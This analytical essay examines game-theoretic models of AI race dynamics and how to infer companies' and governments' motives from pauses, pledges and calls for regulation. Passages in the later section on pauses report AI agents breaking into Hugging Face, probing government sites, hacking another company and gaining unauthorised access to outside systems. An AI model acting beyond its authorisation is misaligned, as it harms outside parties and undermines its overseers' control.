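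Winning safely is worth 1 to a state, and losing to a safe rival is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. W covers the rival's hostility as well as military and economic effects. Loss of control harms both states by C, which can be greater than 1. The remaining variables are the gap in capability between the states and σ, which measures how much luck affects the race and is the inverse of Emery-Xu and colleagues' decisiveness. Roussel and colleagues call σ technological uncertainty and describe it as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but their equations don't include that doubt, because one of the states always wins.

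A state prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival if

C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − exp(−0.15/σ)) × q − 1,

where q is the rival's chance of winning when both pause. A similar formula gives the higher cost at which it would pause even if the rival raced. For two equally capable states the formulas give these values of C:

| | A mutual pause is stable from | A state pauses whatever its rival does from |
|---|---|---|
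| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.81 | 5.91 |

In the top row, a state that would get nothing from a rival's victory is willing to join a pause once it considers losing control 1.59 times as bad as winning is good. Below that ratio, both states race. Between 1.59 and 8.86, they are in a stag hunt, which Roussel and colleagues call the world of Trust, and above 8.86 both pause.

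Two states with identical motives can also act differently because one is ahead. With a capability gap of 0.2, W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the leading state would win 88% of the time if both paused and 62% if it paused alone. Once C reaches 1.35, it therefore pauses whatever its rival does. The trailing state keeps racing until C reaches 3.56, because cutting corners gives it the best chance of overtaking. Each state would act as the other does if their positions were reversed, even though an observer might call one responsible and the other reckless.

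Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as costly, so a moratorium may be closer than people think. The evidence for this is weaker, consisting mostly of open letters, polls and government measures from 2023 and 2024, including an American executive order that Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. None of this affects the algebra, which shows that self-interest can favour a pause, but not that it does now.

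### Racing out of fear

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker conclusion. Two players decide when to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI). The AI is worth V to its owner if it works safely, which it does with probability π. Otherwise it causes a disaster that costs each player D. The player that deploys first pays a cost I and, in the starkest case, takes the whole prize. It can expect

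πV − (1 − π)D − I,

while the other player can expect −(1 − π)D. The disaster term is in both payoffs, so it cancels when a player compares going first with going second. Going first is better as soon as V exceeds I/π, however terrible the disaster.

Suppose π is 0.8, I is 10 and D is 200. Going first beats going second once V passes 12.5, but deploying has a positive expected payoff only once V passes 62.5. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", because players there deploy an AI that they expect to leave them worse off than if nobody had deployed one. If D doubles to 400, the upper end rises to 112.5 and the lower end stays at 12.5, so a worse disaster makes the region larger.

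Concern for the rival's safety would not by itself make a player hold back. Counting the disaster's harm to the rival as well as to itself would lower both of the player's payoffs by the same amount, so the difference between them would not change. The player would lose interest in going first only if it cared less about which of them got the prize.

The "Saviour's Trap" arises when a player believes that its own AI is safer than its rival's. Going first then has a further benefit, which Tan calls the saviour premium:

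D × (π of its own AI − π of the rival's AI).

If the player puts these probabilities at 0.8 and 0.7 and D is 200, the premium is 20. That is more than the cost of deployment, so the player would rather deploy a worthless AI than let its rival go first. The more the player fears a disaster, the larger the premium.

Tan sees this reasoning in the public statements of Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who have all justified competing at the frontier by saying it would be dangerous to leave it to others. Someone who only wanted to win could make the same statements. The trap doesn't require a good motive, because a selfish player that expected to suffer in the disaster would also gain from the premium. A player that also cared about everyone else would have a larger D and therefore a stronger reason to go first.

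Both results depend on comparing going first with going second. Tan defends this comparison by arguing that the race is already under way, so a player that waits must expect its rival to deploy. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a country that does not strike first may keep the peace, and Tan accepts that the prospect of a more destructive war would then deter it from striking. Suppose that each player can also hold, and that nothing happens if both do. The payoffs below assume V = 30, D = 200, equal safety and an even chance of being first when both try to deploy.

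| | Rival holds | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | 0, 0 | −40, −26 |
| Deploy | −26, −40 | −33, −33 |

This is a stag hunt. A player should hold if its rival is at least 21% likely to hold. If D doubles, the threshold falls to 10%, so a worse disaster now encourages restraint. A player that thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's, again with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, needs to be more confident that its rival will hold, but doubling D still lowers its threshold from 40% to 29%. Greater fear of disaster therefore makes this player more eager to deploy if it is certain its rival will, but more willing to hold if there is a fair chance its rival will hold.

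### Helping the safer developer

A careful developer can also add to the danger by affecting its competitors. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) consider a government that can make computing power cheaper for one developer. Developers divide the computing power they buy between safety and performance, which improves their chance of winning. Jensen and colleagues call a developer safety-conscious if it believes that safety is hard to achieve.

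Suppose only the winner can cause a disaster. If one developer is much more safety-conscious than the other, subsidising it makes a safe outcome more likely than giving its competitor the same subsidy. But if it is only somewhat more safety-conscious, the subsidy often makes a safe outcome less likely. If even a losing developer can cause a disaster, a large difference does not guarantee that the more careful developer is the better one to subsidise.

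Jensen and colleagues explain why subsidising the less careful of two developers can be safer, using a variant of the model in which one developer considers a disaster more costly than the other does. If the careful developer receives the subsidy, the careless one cuts corners to keep up, and the careful one may be unable to spend enough on safety to make up for it. If the careless developer receives it, that developer is under less pressure, and the careful one gives up few of its precautions. In one example, where the careful developer considers a disaster twice as costly, subsidising the careless one is safer however steep the trade-off between safety and performance. In another, with different assumptions about how productive spending is, subsidising the careful developer is safer when the trade-off is steep.

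These findings come from solving the model numerically for many combinations of parameter values, so they are not proofs. They also don't cover a developer that cares only about safety. A large enough subsidy to either developer makes a disaster very unlikely, because the competitor can no longer keep up and the subsidized developer can be careful without losing its lead. With smaller subsidies, an adviser who has correctly identified the better-intentioned developer still does not know whether helping it will reduce the risk.

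### Why the models disagree

In the RAND game described earlier, each country chooses only once. Abraham and colleagues also examine a repeated version, in which AGI may arrive in any round and end the game. Each country can threaten to accelerate in every later round if the other ever accelerates.

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a country got 6 if both held back, 7 if it accelerated alone and 5 if both accelerated. In the repeated game, a country that cheats by accelerating gets 7 if AGI arrives before its rival can react and 5 if it arrives later. Ignoring any payoffs before AGI arrives, cheating is worthwhile only if AGI is more than 50% likely to arrive in the round when the country cheats. Two selfish countries can therefore hold back even in a prisoner's dilemma if AGI is not imminent and each quickly notices when the other speeds up.

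Repetition has the opposite effect in another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), which models a United States and China that can sabotage each other. Both would grow fastest by cooperating, but in a single round each does better by sabotaging the other. Repeating the game makes the rivalry worse, as do preemptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce. Root finds that conditions for cooperation could appear once the model includes accumulating risks such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation.

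Much of this difference probably comes from the options the countries have. In Abraham and colleagues' game, a country can get ahead of its rival but cannot disable it, so a country that cheats risks retaliation. A wonder weapon or a successful first strike could leave the victim unable to retaliate, which would remove the threat that sustains cooperation.

The other models differ mainly in what a player gains by holding back.

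| Model | Does holding reduce the danger if the rival races? | Can it lead the rival to hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Fudenberg and Koh | Yes, while the player is ahead | Yes, unless progress stays hidden too long |
| Roussel and colleagues | Yes, if the player still wins | No, both choose once |
| Tan | No, and it adds to the danger if the rival is less careful | No, the rival will deploy anyway |
| Abraham and colleagues, one round | No | No, both choose once |
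| Abraham and colleagues, repeated | No | Yes, through the threat of retaliation |

Tan's model is the only one of these in which players have no reason to hold, because holding doesn't make anyone safer or lead rivals to show restraint in return. That may fairly describe the last weeks of a race between two players that can't observe each other, but it is harder to defend when the race has years left and each side can see most of what the other releases.

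### When motive changes the prediction

The one-shot RAND game can show how much motive matters, if a country gives some weight w to its rival's payoff, as in the discussion of social value orientation. Let G be what a country gains in expected prize by accelerating while its rival holds, before counting the danger. The rival loses the same amount, and both bear the shared cost c. Accelerating is worthwhile if

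w < (G − c) / (G + c).

With G at 2, as in the earlier example, and c at 0.1, a country accelerates unless w is at least 0.90, so even a country that cares almost as much about its rival as about itself will race. If c is 3, it accelerates only if w is below −0.20, meaning it would accept a loss to see its rival do badly. If c is 1, the boundary is 0.33, and ordinary differences in goodwill could decide whether a country accelerates. Motive therefore affects the prediction most when the danger is moderate.

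Even then, a country's motive matters only if it thinks its rival may hold. If the rival accelerates, both countries bear the cost c whatever the first country does, so any country with w below 1 accelerates too. An analyst who knows that a government expects a race can predict its choice in this game without knowing whether it is selfish or fairly generous. Motive can also matter less when a country can observe its rival's progress well. In the repeated game with c = 1, a purely selfish country holds if AGI is less than 50% likely to arrive before its rival can react, whereas in a single round a country needs a w of at least 0.33 to hold.

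A rival's motives can also matter because they affect what it would do after winning. In the example, the loser's payoff, B, was 2. If a country expected the winner to share the benefits generously, B might be 8, and G would fall from 2 to 0.5. With c at 1, the prisoner's dilemma would become a stag hunt. Roussel and colleagues' W has a similar effect, since lowering it from 1 to 0.7 roughly halves the cost at which two equal states can agree to pause. A government may therefore be able to predict that its rival will race without knowing the rival's motives, but still need to know them to decide how much to give up to avoid losing.

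For a company such as Anthropic, Amodei's beliefs about other developers may predict its behaviour better than whether he is sincere. Someone who shared his view that a general halt is infeasible could keep developing at the frontier either to protect humanity or to increase revenue. If Amodei came to believe that competitors would stop and that he could verify that they had, then under the models he would have a reason to stop too, whether he was an idealist or a profit-maximiser, provided he thought the danger great enough.

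## What can a rival's words and actions reveal about its motives?

An analyst can infer a rival's motives only from its words and actions. These are evidence of a motive only if an actor with a different motive would have been less likely to say or do the same. Much of what AI companies said and did in 2026 fails that test, because a company that wanted safety and one that wanted profit would both have had reason to do it.

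### How much one act should change an estimate

Suppose an analyst thinks a company is equally likely to care mainly about safety or mainly about profit. The company then calls for regulation of AI. The analyst believes that a safety-motivated company would do this with probability 0.9 and a profit-motivated one with probability 0.7. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, the probability of a safety motive rises to

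0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.56.

If the company instead pauses its work even though this seriously hurts its own interests, and the analyst puts the two likelihoods at 0.6 and 0.1, the probability rises to 0.86. These likelihoods are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often companies of either kind take such actions. The table also shows what the analyst should conclude if the company does the opposite.

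| What the company does | Likelihood if it wants safety | Likelihood if it wants profit | Probability of a safety motive afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports regulation | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| Does not support regulation | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| Pauses at its own expense | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.86 |
| Does not pause | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.31 |

The pause moves the estimate further than support for regulation does, because a safety-motivated company is six times as likely as the other kind to pause, but only about 1.3 times as likely to support regulation. The analyst would need more than seven independent calls for regulation to learn as much as from one pause, and a company's statements are rarely independent, because one publicity strategy can produce them all. With these numbers, refusing to support regulation is also more informative than supporting it, since most companies of both kinds would support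 it.

The starting estimate matters too. After the same pause, an analyst who started at 0.1 should be at 0.4, and one who started at 0.8 should be at 0.96. If safety-motivated rivals hold and the rest race, a client with the stag-hunt payoffs should hold once the probability that the rival is safety-motivated reaches two-thirds. The pause would then change the advice only from analysts who started between 0.25 and 0.67. Two governments with different starting estimates can therefore see the same pause, update correctly and still disagree about what to do.

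The figure of 0.1 deserves the most scrutiny. If a profit-motivated company would pause 40% of the time rather than 10%, perhaps because it expected regulators or investors to reward the pause, then pausing would raise the estimate only from 0.5 to 0.6. So an analyst trying to judge whether a company has good intentions should spend most of the time estimating how a company without them would have behaved.

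### Four kinds of costly signal

An actor can try to convince others of its good motives by doing something that an actor with worse motives would lose too much by imitating. Political scientists call this a costly signal, in contrast to cheap talk, such as a diplomat's private assurance, which anyone can give without losing anything. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) follows the political scientist Kai Quek in distinguishing four kinds of costly signal by when the actor bears the cost and whether its later conduct changes that cost. *Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), a study from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, applies the same four kinds to AI. The examples in the table come from that study.

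| Kind | When the actor pays | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test AI models |
| Sunk costs | At once, whatever it does later | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Instalment costs | Later, whatever it does | Continuing verification of AI systems, or accounting for the chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | At once, but later conduct can earn some of it back | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

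One act can involve several kinds of cost. A state that builds a military base abroad pays a sunk cost for construction and instalment costs for upkeep. Quek gives bomb shelters as an example of a reducible cost. A state recovers part of the expense of building them only if there is a war, so building them signals willingness to fight.

Patell and Guest want a signal of restraint, and suggest an escrow, in which a third party holds valuable property as a deposit. The United States might keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States broke a promise of restraint, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

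Suppose AI is about to give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all others and keep doing so. A rival that feared for its survival might start a war to prevent this. To reassure such a rival, the United States would have to show that it would not use the advantage to destroy other states.

In the model, a state is either restrained or aggressive, and only that state knows which. It can send a signal before its rival decides whether to attack. War reduces each side's payoff by c. If there is no war, the state acquires its advantage and decides whether to use it against the rival. Using it is worth V to an aggressive state and nothing to a restrained one. As an illustration, suppose c = 10 and V = 30.

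A sunk cost cannot show whether a state is restrained or aggressive. A restrained state would accept a cost of up to 10 to avoid the war. An aggressive state would accept up to 40, because it would avoid the war and also keep its chance of conquest. The aggressive state would therefore accept any cost that the restrained state would. Instalment costs fail for the same reason, since a state bears them whether or not it uses its advantage.

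Tying hands can prevent the war, but usually without revealing the motive. If using the advantage carries a penalty of at least 30, even an aggressive state gains nothing by using it. Both types promise restraint and keep the promise, so the rival never learns which type it was dealing with. A reducible cost works the same way if the state would forfeit a deposit of at least 30 for using the advantage.

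In one variant of the model, the aggressive state fears that the rival will catch up if it doesn't use its advantage, and it considers this at least as bad as a war now. If the penalty is 40 or more, it would rather fight at once than make the promise, so its refusal reveals that it is aggressive.

An adviser may therefore be able to rely on a rival's promise without knowing the rival's motives, provided the penalty for breaking it is large enough. The model also applies to a company's sacrifices. A pause is good evidence of a safety motive if a profit-motivated company would not think it worth the money. But a company that expected its AI to make it dominant might accept a few weeks' delay in order to be trusted until then. Present sacrifices therefore reveal less about an actor's motives when the actor stands to gain more in the end.

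### When power or motives change

A signal sent today has to show how a rival would act if it later became far more powerful, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. A fine that looks enormous now might be trivial to a country whose economy AI had transformed. Other countries normally punish a state for breaking its word when they next deal with it, but a dominant state might not need those dealings. Its own voters might not mind a broken promise to an adversary, especially if they benefited from the breach.

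The same problem affects the escrow. If the third party returned the deposit on a fixed date, an aggressive state could wait until then and attack the next day. It might also use its new power to take the deposit back by force, but it would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time, before the host could destroy the chips. Patell and Guest suggest depositing prized historical artefacts, because AI would not make them more plentiful.

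Amodei made a promise of this kind in Anthropic's November essay. He wrote that the company believes it can build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", as KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reported. Anthropic would have to keep this promise when its models were worth more than ever, and so far the only penalty for breaking it would be damage to its reputation.

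An actor's motives may also change, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. They add that adversaries may expect a change for the worse, because no official has ever held the power that a decisive advantage would bring. Suppose a rival would lose 10 units in a war now and 100 in a later attack by the newly dominant state. The rival will go to war if it thinks the state has more than a 10% chance (10/100) of turning aggressive, even if it is sure that the state's restraint is sincere today.

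This calculation assumes that nothing would stop the state once it had changed. A penalty large enough to deter an aggressive state should also deter one that becomes aggressive later, as long as the penalty still outweighs what the state hopes to gain. Changes of motive therefore do the most damage to signals that only reveal what an actor wants now. Patell and Guest recommend officials with a record of restraint and continued diplomacy, which would at least give the rival fresh evidence. They also propose writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how an AI should behave, and using public procedures that make this commitment hard to remove.

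None of these measures would reassure a rival that was certain of the worst, but a rival with doubts needs less reassurance. In the example, a rival that is sure the state will obtain a decisive advantage can tolerate at most a 10% chance that the state would use it. If the rival instead sees a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible, and a 50% chance that the state would get it if it is possible, the rival can tolerate a 40% chance that the state would use it. Patell and Guest consider this kind of doubt more realistic, so they think restraint is worth comparing with other ways of avoiding war.

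Companies face both problems on a smaller scale. CSET adds that companies may not think about costs the way governments do, and that they send some signals unintentionally. A foreign government may also treat a company's conduct as evidence about the company's home country. Patell and Guest cite 2025 research finding that Chinese military researchers saw Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American power.

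### Why a company that wants profit may ask for regulation

Calls for regulation are weak evidence of a safety motive because rules can be profitable. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the industry's resources are spread over more firms, more of the total goes to speed, and existential risk rises.

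Above a critical market size, the firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained in an account from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, which is also the reason firms race in Tan's suicide region. All the firms might then be better off under rules that slowed everyone down. Bueno de Mesquita, quoted in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, concludes that calls for such rules "need not be interpreted solely as acts of public-minded restraint".

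In the earlier RAND prisoner's dilemma, a purely selfish country would vote for a rule that bound both sides, and would do even better under one that bound only its rival. So analysts can learn more from whether a company supports inspections and penalties it could not escape than from whether it supports regulation in general.

Rules may also keep competitors out. In 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain regulation that would protect it, a practice economists call regulatory capture. According to UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, the journalist Reed Albergotti argues that slowing down would also save AI companies money, because each new generation of models costs far more than the last. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, disagrees that the industry needs to slow down. Each man's position might be sincere, but it is also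 the position we would expect him to take out of self-interest.

The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that AI companies' requests for regulation are regulatory capture. According to UA.News, he argues that real capture happens slowly and mostly behind closed doors, whereas the debate about AI is public and businesses lose influence as an issue becomes politically prominent. This suggests the companies may not get the rules they want, but it doesn't show why they are asking for them.

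If a profit-motivated company were as likely to support regulation as a safety-motivated one, a company's support would leave the analyst's estimate at 0.5. Fast development can be just as uninformative. In the model in *Competitively irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025), all competitors choose the same level of a dangerous activity in equilibrium, even if some value the prize much more than others. The most reckless competitor alone determines whether a given level can be an equilibrium, but an analyst who saw only each competitor's speed could not tell which one was the most reckless.

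### Promises and public statements

In February 2026, Anthropic abandoned a commitment, leaving analysts to interpret the change. It had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, a clear case of tying hands. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

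The safety reading is that a careful company that stops alone only lets less careful ones take over, which is the reasoning behind Tan's Saviour's Trap. The self-interested reading is that the pledge was good publicity while it cost nothing, and Anthropic dropped it when it threatened to become expensive. The change is fairly strong evidence that Anthropic is not a safety-first actor, because such an actor would have been willing to stop even if its rivals continued. It hardly distinguishes a conditional cooperator from a dominance seeker, since both would want to be free of a one-sided promise. The penalty for retreating also seems to have been small, since investors bought $81 billion of the company's shares nine months later.

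The open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, from July, is even less informative about companies. Fudenberg and Koh note that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed the letter, which asks the American government to support international work on tools for slowing AI down. Conditional cooperators need such tools to check that others are slowing down too. But a company that intended to race could also endorse the letter, because it wouldn't have to do anything until the tools existed and somebody used them.

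The only unconditional commitment in Amodei's September essay was to embed outside evaluators in the company. A company motivated by safety might do this to show that it is sincere and persuade others to do the same. A company motivated by profit might also do it, to look responsible shortly before selling shares without having to slow down.

The evaluators are more useful evidence of motive than the rest of the essay because they make later misconduct easier to detect, which a company planning to cut corners should dislike. How much they reveal depends on what they may see and publish. Companies have a genuine reason to limit both, since openness can conflict with security, as CSET warns. In October, Anthropic also agreed to an independent evaluation by METR, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026).

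Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow the pace of AI development and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). He may have shared the concern, or he may not have wanted OpenAI to look less careful than its main competitor. Either motive would explain his agreement, so it reveals little about which he had. His promise will reveal a little more once evaluators are working at OpenAI.

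Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). If most companies of both kinds would have agreed with Amodei, Zuckerberg's refusal is more informative than Altman's agreement. With the illustrative likelihoods above, it would lower an estimate of 0.5 to 0.25. That update would be too hasty, because Zuckerberg may think that each company can manage its own risks, and the delay is some evidence that Meta tries to. Less charitably, Meta may think it is behind and not want a slowdown that would keep it there. The delay might also have been prudent business. KTVU lists an incident in August in which Muse hacked another company after an error in a security test.

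In November the two leading companies made proposals that would bind them to different degrees. Amodei asked Congress for mandatory testing and a regulator that could ban the release of a dangerous model. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a flexible limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. UA.News notes that they did not specify the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the limit. They proposed to track progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but OpenAI's chief scientist admitted that laboratories calculate it differently. The limit could therefore be hard to enforce, because it would be hard to show that a company had broken it.

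Amodei's proposal would put more of a burden on Anthropic if it became law, but making the proposal puts almost none on it. The company's private requests may be better evidence of its motives. In October somebody leaked a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress, and one of its main lobbyists then publicly promised to revise the part about whether federal rules would override state laws. In the November essay Amodei said that states should remain free to set stricter rules. Critics can say he changed position because of the leak, and defenders can say the company listened. Either way, the leak let outsiders compare a public position with a draft written for a smaller audience.

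Even a company's insistence that government should lead has an innocent explanation. Competitors that agree to slow down might be breaking antitrust law, and OpenAI has asked lawmakers whether such an agreement would be illegal.

### Pauses after an accident

OpenAI gave up more by pausing training in 2026 than by making any of these statements. In July its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). After further incidents, it paused the training of its latest models again in September, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026). It then shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

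A company that feared losing control of its models would have done all this, but so, very probably, would one that feared lawsuits and official investigations. If the probabilities of these actions are 0.95 under the first motive and 0.8 under the second, an observer who began by thinking the two motives equally likely should raise the probability of the first only to 0.54. Anthropic's measures after its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems also fit both motives. The newsletter The Signal reported in August that the company had paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and had paused riskier training for several weeks. It had since restarted most of that training under closer monitoring.

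Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was probably the most expensive of OpenAI's decisions, because the company gave up a planned product. But the model had acted without authorisation, and few businesses would pay for an agent that exceeds its instructions, so either commercial interest or concern for safety could explain the decision. It would be stronger evidence of concern for safety if the model had served its customers perfectly and endangered only other people.

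KTVU reports that OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns. If so, the episode shows that researchers can sometimes win an internal dispute and stop a release. Knowing this may help predict the company's next decision better than a single figure for its motive would, though nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the researchers would have prevailed without the summer's publicity.

Restraint that looks voluntary can also be the result of a government request. OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited group in the summer, reportedly because the American government had asked it to, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Someone who knew only about the limited release might have credited the company with caution. Before treating restraint as evidence of a company's motives, an analyst should find out whether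 the company could have refused.

### Restraint without an obvious trigger

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview is closer to a case where the danger fell on outsiders. In April 2026 the company published a 244-page report on the model but declined to release the model widely because it was so good at hacking, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*. Anthropic gave selected technology companies access so they could strengthen their defences first.

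Many customers would have paid for the model, so a company interested only in this quarter's revenue would have been less likely to hold it back. A company with a longer view might still have done so, because the decision let Anthropic avoid blame for any crimes committed with the model, gain publicity and strengthen its ties with important partners. The decision is stronger evidence of a safety motive than a pause after an accident, but weaker than if Anthropic had expected nothing in return.

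The delay that Amodei announced on 30 November is harder to assess. He said that no safety incident had caused it, so the explanation for OpenAI's pauses does not apply. No promise had forced the company to stop either, since it had weakened its pledge in February. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' capabilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Such a move slows a company's progress, but smaller research projects continued, which would make up some of the lost time.

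Anthropic also says it has fixed more than 18,000 weaknesses in its internal systems. This is poor evidence of motive, because any company would want to stop competitors from stealing its models. Patell and Guest make a similar point about research into getting AI to follow its specification. Developers want AI to do this anyway, so only effort beyond the normal amount can signal anything.

The company has also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help improve the next one. UNN points out that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for the whole industry, and attributes the difference to pressure from investors. A conditional cooperator would act this way, doing a little alone and offering to do more if others have to do it too, but so would a company that wanted credit for supporting the longer wait without having to wait that long itself.

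The rise in Anthropic's share price does not show that the November delay cost the company nothing. UA.News reports that on the same day a broker began recommending the shares and the company joined a major stock index, so investors were not necessarily welcoming the delay. Amodei also could not have counted on the rise when he made the decision. If a profit-motivated company would have delayed with a probability between 0.1 and 0.4, and a safety-motivated one with a probability of 0.6, then the delay raises the estimated probability that Anthropic is motivated by safety from 0.5 to between 0.60 and 0.86. Nobody outside the company can narrow that range without seeing the original training schedule.

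Anthropic's actions in January may help reveal its motives. Amodei has said the company will extend the delay if the safety work is not far enough along. An extension would distinguish concern for safety from a profit motive better than the first six weeks of delay did, especially if a competitor had released a stronger model in the meantime, because a profit-motivated company would then have more to lose by waiting. Starting on time would reveal much less, since a company that cared about safety would also start if it had finished the work.

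## Should a government be modelled as a single actor with a single aim?

The people who speak for a government often do not control what it does, which makes its motives harder to read than a company's. Most models of the AI race leave this out. In the RAND game, each country has one set of payoffs, as if it were a person. Many policy writers make the same simplification. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), a study for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, describes AI as a "first-past-the-post" contest between the United States and China.

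Treating a government as one person can lead an analyst to misjudge its motives. If one ministry pays for faster development and another delays it, a foreign observer may conclude that the government is indecisive or lying.

### Three explanations of a government's conduct

In *Essence of Decision* (1971), a book about the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the American political scientist Graham Allison compared three ways to explain what governments do.

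The rational-actor explanation treats the government as one person who has goals, compares the options and picks the best. An analyst who uses it looks for a goal that the government's action would serve. The Soviet Union, for example, may have put nuclear missiles in Cuba to make up for America's lead in long-range missiles.

The organisational explanation treats the government as a set of organisations that follow routines. Leaders can choose only among things these organisations know how to do, and the organisations do them in their usual way. The Soviet Union shipped its missiles to Cuba in great secrecy, but the crews then left the launch sites uncamouflaged, and American spy planes photographed them. A single actor that wanted secrecy would have hidden the sites. Allison argued that the crews built the sites as they did at home, where they had no need to hide them.

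The bargaining explanation focuses on individual officials, who hold different posts and want different things. What the government does depends on who has a say and who argues well, and it may be something none of them wanted at the start. President Kennedy settled on a naval blockade of Cuba after days of argument among his advisers, several of whom had wanted air strikes.

An analyst of AI policy would look for different evidence for each explanation. A new subsidy for data centres might result from a national goal, a ministry's routine spending, or a minister winning an argument within the government.

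### Why a divided government looks undecided

Suppose a government has two factions, one that always wants to hold and one that always wants to race. They fight over each decision separately, and the faction that wants to hold wins 60% of the time. Foreigners see a government that holds in one quarter and races in the next, although everyone inside it knows what they want.

An alternative model is a united government whose motive is fixed but hidden. Foreigners think there is a 60% chance that it always holds and a 40% chance that it always races. Both models give the same forecast for the first decision but different forecasts for the next one.

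| Rival | Chance that it holds at first | Chance that it holds again after holding once |
|---|---|---|
| United, with a hidden motive | 60% | 100% |
| Divided, with a new fight each time | 60% | 60% |

With the stag-hunt payoffs used earlier, a client should hold only if its rival is at least two-thirds likely to hold. At first it should race whether the rival is united or divided. After seeing the rival hold once, it should hold against a united rival but keep racing against a divided one, because a divided government's choice shows only which faction won that time. Costly signals are therefore weaker evidence of a divided government's future conduct than of a united one's.

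The client may be able to influence which faction wins. Suppose the rival decides after seeing the client's choice. If the client holds, the careful faction can argue that restraint is safe, and its chance of winning rises to 70%. If the client races, that chance falls to 50%. Holding is then worth 2.8 to the client and racing 2.5, whereas if the client's choice had no effect on the dispute, holding would be worth 2.4 and racing 2.6. Restraint could also backfire if it let the other faction argue that the client had left the lead open to anyone who wanted it.

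Factions may also control different decisions. If an industry ministry controls funding and a security ministry controls permission to release products, the government may pay for rapid development and then delay the release. An observer might infer that the government wants to advance quickly but carefully, when the industry ministry wants only speed and the security ministry wants only control.

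### Bargaining at home and abroad

Leaders who negotiate with a foreign government also need support at home. The political scientist Robert Putnam called this a two-level game in his article *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988). A leader's "win-set" is the set of agreements that would win enough support at home. Two leaders can reach a lasting deal only if their win-sets overlap.

Suppose China would allow inspections of its AI laboratories in return for permission to buy American chips. Its ministries and companies insist on at least 200,000 chips a year, and the US Congress will accept at most 300,000, so a deal could be made at any number in between. If an election brings in a Congress that will accept only 150,000, no deal is possible, although neither president has changed his mind.

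Domestic opposition can help a negotiator. An American president who can show that Congress will reject anything above 220,000 has a good reason to refuse 280,000. The other side then has to work out whether the opposition is real or an excuse.

Putnam also distinguished voluntary defection, in which a leader breaks an agreement because he expects to gain, from involuntary defection, in which he cannot get it accepted or carried out at home. The adversarial assumption covers only the voluntary kind. A penalty may deter a leader tempted to cheat, but it will do little to prevent defection by one who has lost control of his legislature.

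Putnam's idea of domestic approval includes any decision needed to carry out the agreement, not only a formal vote. It therefore also applies to China, where ministries, provinces and companies have to do what the leadership has promised.

### Is China racing for AGI?

Analysts disagree about whether China is racing to build AGI or concentrating on using existing AI. This is one of the three questions behind the "eight worlds" in Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an essay on American strategy. The essay suggests that even if China is not racing, it may occasionally produce a large model to push the United States to concentrate on the frontier.

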